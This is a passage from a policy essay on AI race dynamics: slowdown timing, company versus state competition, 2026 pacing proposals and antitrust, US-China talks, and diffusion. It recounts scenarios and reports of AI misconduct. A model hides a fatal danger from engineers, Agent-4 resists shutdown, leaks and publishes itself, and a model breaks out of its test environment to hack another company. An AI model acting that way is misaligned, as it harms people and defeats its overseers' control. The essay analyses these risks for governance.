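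Whoever decides also needs the means to carry out the decision. The monitoring devices for Plan A take a year or two to develop. In *AI 2027*, the vote comes about two months before the last realistic chance to keep control, so a treaty that depended on these devices could not be ready in time. In *AI 2040*, the president has about a year before AI automates coding, which is still too short. Until the devices are ready, the team relies on a pause on training and a rough count of chips, which inspectors can check without new technology.

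### Early or late?

Waiting to slow down has advantages, because the evidence of danger is better by then and a month of delay is more useful. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown matters most when AI is already speeding up its own development, because going too fast is then riskier and the AIs are clever enough to help with alignment and governance. A fixed limit on computing power instead causes most of its delay while models are still weak.

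A late choice also leaves fewer options. There is no time to train inspectors or agree on terms, so decision makers turn to measures that need nobody else's consent, such as seizing companies, attacking a rival's data centres or carrying on. Plans B, C and D are all of this kind. A leader who is only two months ahead cannot spend six months on safety, whatever the evidence shows.

Choosing early keeps all five plans open, but leaders would have to accept sacrifices before anyone can prove the danger. Convincing proof might never arrive in time. Kokotajlo warns that a clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. There is partial evidence, such as the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo regards this as a small example of losing control, but someone who trusts the companies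 to fix such faults will see a repairable security failure.

Starting early has another drawback. Alexander worries that hidden chips, ordinary diplomatic quarrels and cheaper computing will weaken the agreement over time. A deal that began in 2027 would have to survive several years before AI was good enough to do much alignment research, which would use up part of the decade or two he thinks it could last.

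One way around the dilemma is to prepare early and decide late. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid overregulating now while building the ability to act. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. This preparation would have helped in every scenario in the table whose outcome depends on a decision. It requires giving up far less than a slowdown does, so leaders can support it without being sure that superintelligence is close. But a government could also keep preparing and never act.

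Rules that have a large effect only if the danger appears avoid some of that problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use AI for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. If progress is gradual, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows research, but if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the rule slows that improvement sharply. People who doubt that this will happen can accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. Congress could then pass the law before there was proof of the danger, and nobody would have to recognise the branch point when it came.

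Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the president elected in November 2028 takes office in January 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore implies an even chance that the choice in *AI 2040* would reach the president too late.

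## Who is racing: companies or states?

The phrase "the AI race" covers two contests, one between companies for customers and investment and another between governments for power. Using one phrase for both makes it easy to miss that a US president who chose in 2029 to slow AI down could order American companies to do it but could only bargain with China.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the threat of a Chinese AGI as a justification. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

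This evidence concerns the Chinese state more than Chinese companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves mention that models from the Chinese firms Zhipu and DeepSeek matched Western ones in 2024. A company can try to build the most advanced models even if its government doubts that AGI will arrive soon, so American companies may face serious foreign competitors whether or not Beijing is racing. Beijing could also change its mind. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

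### The two contests compared

| | Between companies | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | Customers, investors and the money to build the next model | Military and economic advantage over a rival |
| Who decides | Chief executives and boards | Heads of government |
| What rivals learn | A good deal, from released products, published research and staff who change jobs | The same public information, plus whatever spies can steal |
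| Which rules bind | National law, including the law against collusion | Agreements that either government can abandon |
| What stopping takes | A law or an order from the government | A deal that each side can check |

In the 2013 race model, the same reduction in enmity can improve safety more in a race between companies than in one between countries. Suppose two companies have a capability gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2, while two countries are further apart and more hostile, with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8. The leader's safety, the gap divided by enmity, is 0.5 in both races. If enmity falls by 0.1 in each, the leading company's safety rises to 1, meaning it takes every precaution, while the leading country's rises only to 0.57. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small reduction in enmity can greatly increase safety when rivals are close and only mildly hostile.

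Companies also have a government above them, while the United States and China have no higher authority. A government can set a minimum level of safety, send in inspectors or force a merger even if the companies don't trust one another.

### A close race at home

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a comfortable lead over its American competitors. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

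With rivals this close, the companies hurry to sell their best AI agents. Some executives want to keep scarce chips for research and give engineers time to fix faults, but others say they need early sales to pay for the next data centres. In mid-2027 a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update its medication-dispensing software. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the danger but did not warn the engineers.

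Protests follow, and Congress requires the companies to hand their frontier models to the Department of Energy for testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, compared with 7 percent at Elaris and only 3 percent at OpenBrain.

The companies also make different technical choices. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph switch to a faster kind of reasoning that people cannot read. To protect its reputation for reliability, Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer and falls behind. It adopts the faster kind only after NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of models helps it do so safely. Its next model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned.

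OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, and in October a memo about it reaches the press. Elaris and NeuroMorph then merge to try to beat OpenBrain to superintelligence. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other, then tells OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. In early November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20 percent of its total computing power to alignment and control. The American race ends about a month after the leak.

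Ending the race with China is much harder. Agent-4, expecting a shutdown, has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, which helps DeepCent overtake the Americans. Agent-4 then publishes itself online, and more than a dozen governments start using it. The United States agrees to a treaty after Iran attacks an Elaris data centre and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. Until new chips are ready, inspectors enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Elara-3 has negotiated a separate bargain that gives the two misaligned AIs three quarters of outer space. Washington knows about this bargain, but Beijing does not.

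Readers cannot tell how much of this comes from the closer race, because the story also changes other premises. Agent-4 now resists its shutdown. Kokotajlo concedes in his comments that Max Harms was right to object to Agent-4's passivity in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government reacts more competently. Its main writer, Steven, says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

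Steven expects a close race to have three effects. Companies put less of their computing power into safety, which makes disaster more likely. They release powerful models earlier, so the public sees the dangers sooner. And there are more kinds of powerful AI, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not. He gives the first effect little weight in the story because OpenBrain already devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*. This is reasonable for a sequel, but it means the scenario mostly leaves out the effect that the formal race models treat as the main one. If a sole leader would have devoted 20 percent to safety, two rivals a month behind could do far more damage than they do here.

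Early release helps only if people notice the warnings it produces. One commenter on the scenario doubts that four deaths would change policy and guesses that it would take about 10,000. The events of 2026 suggest a lower threshold, at least for the industry. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and within about two months the heads of three leading laboratories had called for slower progress. But the accident happened in a test of an unreleased model, so that warning did not come from a race to market.

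### Four combinations

Since companies and states can each race or cooperate, there are four possible cases.

| | States race | States cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies race** | *AI 2027* before the vote: OpenBrain stays ahead of its American rivals, and Washington prefers a wider lead over China to a treaty. | *AI 2040*, Plan A after 2030: companies compete to build and sell models below a ceiling that Washington and Beijing raise together. |
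| **Companies cooperate** | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: American companies merge their projects, and the President races China. | The 2026 scenario in 2028: Elaris runs a merged American project, and a treaty first bans AI research and then sets a speed limit. |

Restraint by states usually restrains companies too. Under Plan A, companies can race only up to the ceiling, so they compete mostly for customers. The top-right cell would describe a full race between companies only if the governments cooperated on something other than pace. Restraint by companies does not restrain states in the same way, as the merger in the slowdown ending shows.

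The cooperation in the bottom row is also partly forced, because in both stories the President makes some of the companies combine. In 2026, several real companies tried to cooperate voluntarily.

### What companies tried in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives his two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, leaving less time for safety research between generations of models, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were too weak. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined his call the same day.

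Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access. Second, companies would coordinate on the pace of progress. Third, governments would cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Altman promised to match it. That step is the kind of monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh recommend for their two pacing firms. It does not slow anyone down by itself, and it can reassure rivals only if the evaluators are allowed to publish enough of what they see.

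On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord provides for monitoring but does not limit how fast companies can train new models.

The second step faces an obstacle in American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation, and that an existing law protecting joint research gives only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of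 calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes a broader request by AI companies to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, was openly hostile. He said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

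Other critics say the companies don't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". The division's current head offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

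Much of this disagreement comes from treating cooperation and slowdown as the same thing. Lehane was talking about conversations on safety. The closest official precedent, a 2014 policy statement by the two enforcement agencies, covers the exchange of technical data about cyberattacks. According to the Mondaq analysis, it does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. Alder and Birch can probably exchange testers legally, and Alder is allowed to slow down alone, but both companies could end up in court if they agreed to cap the size of their training runs.

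Even the appearance of an agreement may be enough for a lawsuit. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a suit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is so far unproven, but it shows a difficulty with tacit restraint, since several companies slowing down at once looks suspicious even without a written agreement.

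In mid-November, it was still unclear how antitrust law would treat an agreement between companies to slow AI development. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether such an agreement is ordinary safety cooperation or conduct that needs special protection. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and it can already review a proposed collaboration in advance. A company could submit a narrow pacing plan for review, which would probably tell the industry more about the legal limits than further public argument.

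### What governments tried in 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think such talks would teach Washington about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want dialogue as a way to gather intelligence on a rival.

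China's Commerce Ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and counts the November meeting as the first, while *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers to the "next round" of an AI dialogue in November.

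Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as topics for the U.S.-China talks. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

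Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It would also be hard to verify, since outside observers cannot tell whether an officer or a program approved a strike. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing.

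These measures are forms of cooperation, but none of them limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Several company leaders say they want to slow down together but fear that the law forbids it. No law prevents the two presidents from agreeing to slow down, but neither has proposed it.

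### How the two races are tied

Defenders of the single word "race" can answer that the company contest and the state contest drive each other. Companies cite China when they argue against regulation, and the argument has reached the White House, where Trump has long said that regulating AI would help China take the lead. If American companies had no foreign rival to point to, a law that slowed them all equally would be much easier to pass.

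Governments also depend on the companies. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are using. Even the incident channel relies on private firms. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. If American companies had no duty to report, Washington might learn about such a break-in from Beijing.

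The strongest link between the race among companies and the race among states is the size of the American lead. If that lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and all the American laboratories agreed to spend four months on tests, they would have two months left, and another four-month delay would put them behind. A domestic slowdown that solves the race between companies can therefore make the race between states closer, which puts pressure on companies to skip the next round of tests.

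That calculation assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's. In the 2026 scenario it depends heavily on it, because DeepCent makes both of its big jumps with stolen American models. The AI Futures Project's case for regulating American companies first relies on the same dependence. How far this holds in reality depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Chinese companies that already match the frontier with their own methods would lose little if they had no American models to copy.

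Washington can also try to lengthen its lead, which would give American companies more time to spend on safety. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the chip restrictions among the sources of friction. Although the restrictions make it easier for American companies to slow down, they also make it harder to persuade China to do the same.

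These ties make it risky to deal with one contest and ignore the other, but the two remain separate. They also suggest that governments should bind their own companies first, since they can do that without a treaty, and a treaty on AI is worth little until each government can do it. Some American politicians want to start there. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and as long as that is American policy, his negotiators can't offer China limits on American companies in exchange for limits on Chinese ones.

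## Is the race for the best model or for wide use?

A country can lead in AI by building the most capable models or by using AI more widely than its rivals. One country can hold the first lead while another holds the second. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that American companies build the strongest models. China's policymakers, and its AI industry as a whole, care more about running models cheaply, getting people to use them and building them into machines.

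The race models and *AI 2027* describe a contest to build the best AI model, which ends when one side wins. If wide use matters more, the contest between the United States and China has no end, and holding back means something different.

### Why the inventor may not gain most

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the case for diffusion in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in nearly every part of an economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that a technology has a large effect only when it reaches the people who could use it. The country that spreads such a technology fastest therefore gains most, even if someone else invented it.

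Ding explains shifts in economic power by how widely one broadly useful technology spread, whereas scholars have usually looked at which country dominated the newest industries. In his account, Britain pulled ahead during the first industrial revolution because iron machinery spread through many trades, and Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build and repair it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across American manufacturing. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in several electronics industries. Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so to the wider spread of computers through the American economy.

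If Ding is right, training many ordinary engineers adds more to a country's power than employing the few who make breakthroughs. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), a podcast interview, applies the same argument to the United States and China. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Ding has argued that China is much worse at spreading new technology than most accounts imply. He calls strong invention combined with weak spread a "diffusion deficit", and thinks a rising power with this problem is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest.

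Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and they have the same weakness as Scharre's comparison with electricity, because in each one the technology took decades to spread.

### What if the technology does research?

Unlike electricity, an AI that could do AI research would improve itself, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Its owner might pull far ahead while other countries were still installing last year's model. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains how this idea shapes debate in San Francisco and Washington. If automating AI research decides the contest, whoever does it first wins, and China's robots and cheap open models are largely irrelevant.

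Such an AI might also remove the obstacle that slowed diffusion in Ding's cases, where countries needed thousands of people with new skills before a technology could spread. If an AI could write a hospital's software and teach the staff to use it, the hospital would need fewer people with those skills.

The main reply is that software cannot improve itself for long without more chips and electricity. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that technologies normally show diminishing returns and that AI will probably be limited in the end by hardware, industrial capacity and power, where China may have the advantage. They overstate that advantage when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. Chan's figures are lower but still striking. China added over 540 gigawatts in 2025, and took four years to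 add as much capacity as the whole American grid has.

Many Chinese researchers also doubt that software alone leads to human-level AI. Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Z.ai, describes a model that acts on the physical world through a robot body, observes the result and learns from it. That cycle would be much slower than one in which AI rewrites its own code. Qian points out that each country's theory suits its resources. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they have a reason to favour a theory in which chips matter less, while American companies have plenty of chips and less manufacturing. Neither side's confidence is good evidence about how AI will develop.

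Ding's pattern should hold if AI research soon runs into limits outside the computer. If it does not, his historical cases are a poor guide, because none of them involves a technology that could invent its own successor.

### What Washington says it wants

Arbel and Tokson quote the opening claim of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This is a claim about wide use, since an ecosystem consists of the companies and people who build on a technology. But the plan also compares the contest to the space race, which had a finish line. American policy has since mixed the race for wide use with the race for the best model.

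The idea that the race has a finish line came partly from the AI industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three beliefs became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Officials in the Biden administration concluded that they had to keep China from getting there first, and they tried to do so by restricting chips. The Trump administration has kept restrictions on chips but dropped many of the Biden-era safety rules.

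American spending also favours the best model. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned over $53 billion across three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average for the four American companies.

Some American policy does aim at wide use. As Chan notes, the Action Plan recognises that the United States lacks strong open models, which developers can download, adapt and run on their own computers. He suggests that the government pay American companies to make them. The companies have little reason to do so without payment, because they earn far more by charging for access to closed models.

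### Is Beijing pursuing superintelligence?

China's main programme, the AI Plus initiative, aims for wide use of AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and new smart devices to reach over 70 percent penetration by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology, much as Ding does.

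China's handling of chips supports his view. The United States began allowing sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, but the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold by spring 2026. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the race within a few years would probably have let its companies buy the chips. China seems to have preferred to protect its own chipmakers, which makes sense if it expects a long contest.

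Other evidence suggests that Beijing's interest in AGI is growing, though the Chinese term is ambiguous. Chan observed in his newsletter, High Capacity, that official texts used the terms for AGI and AI almost interchangeably. Qian argues that they can no longer be read that way. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and lists this separately from its support for general-purpose models. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

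Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further and argues that Beijing is pursuing both diffusion and AGI. The state builds computing centres and sets standards, and companies turn research breakthroughs into products. Its evidence includes a statement by Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The statement shows what Alibaba wants investors and customers to believe. It is weaker evidence of the government's aims, although the government can direct Alibaba when it chooses to.

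Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because AGI does not appear in the Five-Year Plan's executive summary and officials mostly want AI to solve more immediate problems, such as a shrinking workforce. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

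The work of laboratories may matter more than official documents. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers consider purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai claimed that its system had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, but Qian thinks both are attempting it.

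### Who uses more AI?

Figures for adoption count very different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 million daily users of Doubao | People who use one Chinese chatbot, made by ByteDance, on a given day | Whether they use it for work |
| Over 700 million downloads of Qwen models | Copies of Alibaba's open models, taken by anyone in the world | How many copies are in use, or where |
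| Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese | Traffic through one service that gives developers access to many models | Use that customers buy directly from the model's maker |
| 54 percent of new industrial robots go to China | Robots installed in factories | Whether AI controls them |
| Over 60 percent of American workers are "exposed" to AI, against about 40 percent in China | Jobs that AI could affect | Whether anyone in those jobs uses AI |

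Graylin reports all five. None gives the share of firms or workers who use AI, so they cannot show which country is ahead in Ding's sense. A survey could, but only if researchers asked the same question in both countries, because the answer depends on the wording. A firm whose manager once tried a chatbot would answer yes to "Has your business ever used AI?" and no to "Did your business use AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks?"

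The figures show that Chinese models are popular abroad. Chan adds that on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads. But the popularity of a country's models doesn't measure diffusion in that country. Chan gives the example of Airbnb, an American company whose customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. On Ding's argument, this adds to American diffusion, because an American firm is becoming more productive with a Chinese model that it gets almost for free. China can therefore lead in downloads and still, as Ding holds, spread technology poorly at home.

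### Does anyone cross a finish line?

The belief that the AI race has a finish line depends on the idea, as American Affairs describes it, that AGI is a threshold beyond which progress accelerates towards superintelligence. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, thinks there is no such threshold. He expects AI to improve continuously in many ways, with rivals copying each advance.

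Arbel and Tokson give the best recent example of copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors turned to it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. Rivals also learn by distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chan thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that the Chinese companies have also made innovations of their own.

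Not all knowledge spreads this fast. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The chip-printing machines matter more for AI than Arbel and Tokson allow, since they make the chips that train frontier models. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy these machines and get worse results from older equipment, so the means of running AI at scale spread more slowly than AI methods do.

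A leader could also stop showing its rivals what is possible. DeepSeek learned from o1 because OpenAI released it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company, and DeepCent catches up only by stealing one. Better security would prevent such theft, although Arbel and Tokson doubt that private companies can keep out a determined state.

The strongest argument for a lasting lead is again that an AI might improve itself. Arbel and Tokson respond that even self-improvement would produce a lasting advantage only if growth were exponential. Suppose Alder and Birch follow the same path of progress, with Birch always six months behind. The table shows the ratio of Alder's AI capability to Birch's on three invented paths.

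| Month | Steady additions | Doubling every six months | Doubling ever faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 23 | 1.3 | 2 | 7 |

On the path of steady additions, capability rises by its starting amount every six months, and Birch's six-month delay matters less and less. If capability instead doubles every six months, Birch always has half of Alder's. On the last path, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the same delay becomes a huge gap. No real system could keep this up, because Alder would run out of chips or electricity. If Birch had as many chips, it would reach the same ceiling six months later. Even on this path, the most favourable to Alder, its advantage is very large but brief, and it becomes decisive only if Alder uses those months to stop Birch.

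Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about states. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission, and they call a surprise attack of this kind a moral abomination. This moral objection is a good reason for a government not to attempt such an attack, but it does not show that the attack would fail. It also does not reassure a rival, which has to consider what the leader could do as well as what it ought to do.

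Graylin's argument about military use bears more directly on whether the attempt would work. An AI model can take more than 12 months to get approval for classified American military work. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. If an army needs a year to start using a model and its country's lead lasts six months, the lead ends before it can affect a war. CNAS argues more generally that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by applying it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost.

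An advocate of the threshold could answer that approval is slow because people do it, and a superintelligence might plan its own use and produce its own weapons. A frightened government could also skip the approval. Either route would hand military power to a system nobody had properly tested, so the fastest way to turn a short lead into a decisive one would also carry the greatest risk of losing control.

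CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. This suggests that the second country might be able to catch up, since such preparation would be pointless if the first could prevent it. CNAS also warns that nobody may be able to tell when a country has reached AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this uncertainty could lead to a preventive war, because a government that merely suspected a rival was close might attack the rival's data centres or, in Beijing's case, move against Taiwan, whose factories make the chips. Leaders who believe that the first country to reach AGI wins the race can therefore do great damage when they think that point is near, even if they are wrong about what winning would bring.

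### Scenarios without a winner

In a scenario about diffusion, power shifts gradually, with no decisive moment like OpenBrain's committee vote. Suppose wider use of AI makes one country's economy grow by 3 percent a year while its rival's grows by 2 percent. If the economies start at the same size, the faster-growing one is 2 percent larger after two years and 22 percent larger after twenty. A government that falls behind has time to change its schools, its laws or its choice of models. Leaders also have less reason to gamble on a sprint.

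The two kinds of race also carry different safety risks. In *AI 2027*, one misaligned model can kill everyone. In a contest over use, thousands of organisations install AI, and some install it badly. If 10,000 hospitals each had a one in a thousand chance of a serious AI accident in a year, about ten would have one, and the others could learn from those accidents. But if the hospitals all relied on the same model, one flaw could cause accidents at many of them at once. Developers have built more than 180,000 models from Qwen, and a hidden flaw in the original could pass to many of them.

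The safety tax is also different for a company trying to win users, because safeguards mainly raise its prices and make its product less convenient rather than delay its work, as they do for a company trying to build the best model. Graylin says that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones, which leaves little room for expensive safeguards. A US government centre and others have tested the Chinese models and found them easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. Makers of open models also cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

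Cooperation would then have to cover how models are used. Most proposals for a halt centre on a ban on training, which would not end a contest over diffusion because people could go on using existing models, as they do in Plan S of *AI 2040*. Chan recommends common safety protocols and a channel through which the United States and China could share signs of misuse. He worries that an attacker could split a plan between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees all of it. Neither country would have to slow its research to prevent this.

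Market access could give such standards some force. The United States and China might accept each other's safety tests, so that a model that passed could be sold in both countries, or each might demand that its trading partners follow its own rules. The Harvard Kennedy School asks what would happen to American influence if DeepSeek and the chipmaker Huawei built a joint AI system and exported it to poorer countries. Inspectors could check these standards more easily than a limit on secret training, because they could buy the product and test it. But closing a market to an unsafe open model would not keep it out, because developers can download it without buying anything.

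Graylin argues that the United States and China should both pursue practical uses of AI first, then pursue superintelligence together once they understand the dangers. He compares the situation to a stag hunt in which superintelligence is the stag, which the United States is chasing alone, and practical uses are the hares, which China is collecting. The comparison holds only if no country can build superintelligence alone, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

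His plan also depends on nobody building superintelligence while both countries concentrate on use. Wide use makes it harder to guarantee that nobody will, because customers pay for the data centres that train the next models. A trade agreement that opened each country's market to the other's AI without limiting training would give companies on both sides more money to race.

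## Can AI be made safe without international cooperation?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit it. For now, safety depends on what companies and governments do without a deal between the main rivals. Precautions might burden developers so little that they take them anyway. Customers and courts might reward them, or national laws might require them. A country that is ahead could use its lead to slow down, or could try to become too strong for anyone to challenge. Rivals could hold one another back with threats.

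### If precautions are cheap

A developer will take precautions without any agreement if it gains more from them than it loses. In the 2013 race model, where complete safety sets a developer back one point, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity. If complete safety sets a developer back *k* points instead, the leader's safety is the gap divided by *k* times enmity. Alder, whose safety was 0.5 in the earlier example, would take every precaution if *k* were 0.5. Halving the safety tax helps as much as halving enmity and doesn't require diplomacy.

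But the tax may rise as systems become more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays within the range of capability that its safety techniques can handle. Safety research widens that range, and tests warn the developer when its AI is about to leave it, but the warning helps only if the developer can then hold back. Testing is a small burden compared with holding back, so the tax can look low for years and then rise sharply the first time an important test fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a race devalues much of the technical research its advocates are counting on, since a large part of that research consists of tests.

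### If customers, insurers and courts reward safety

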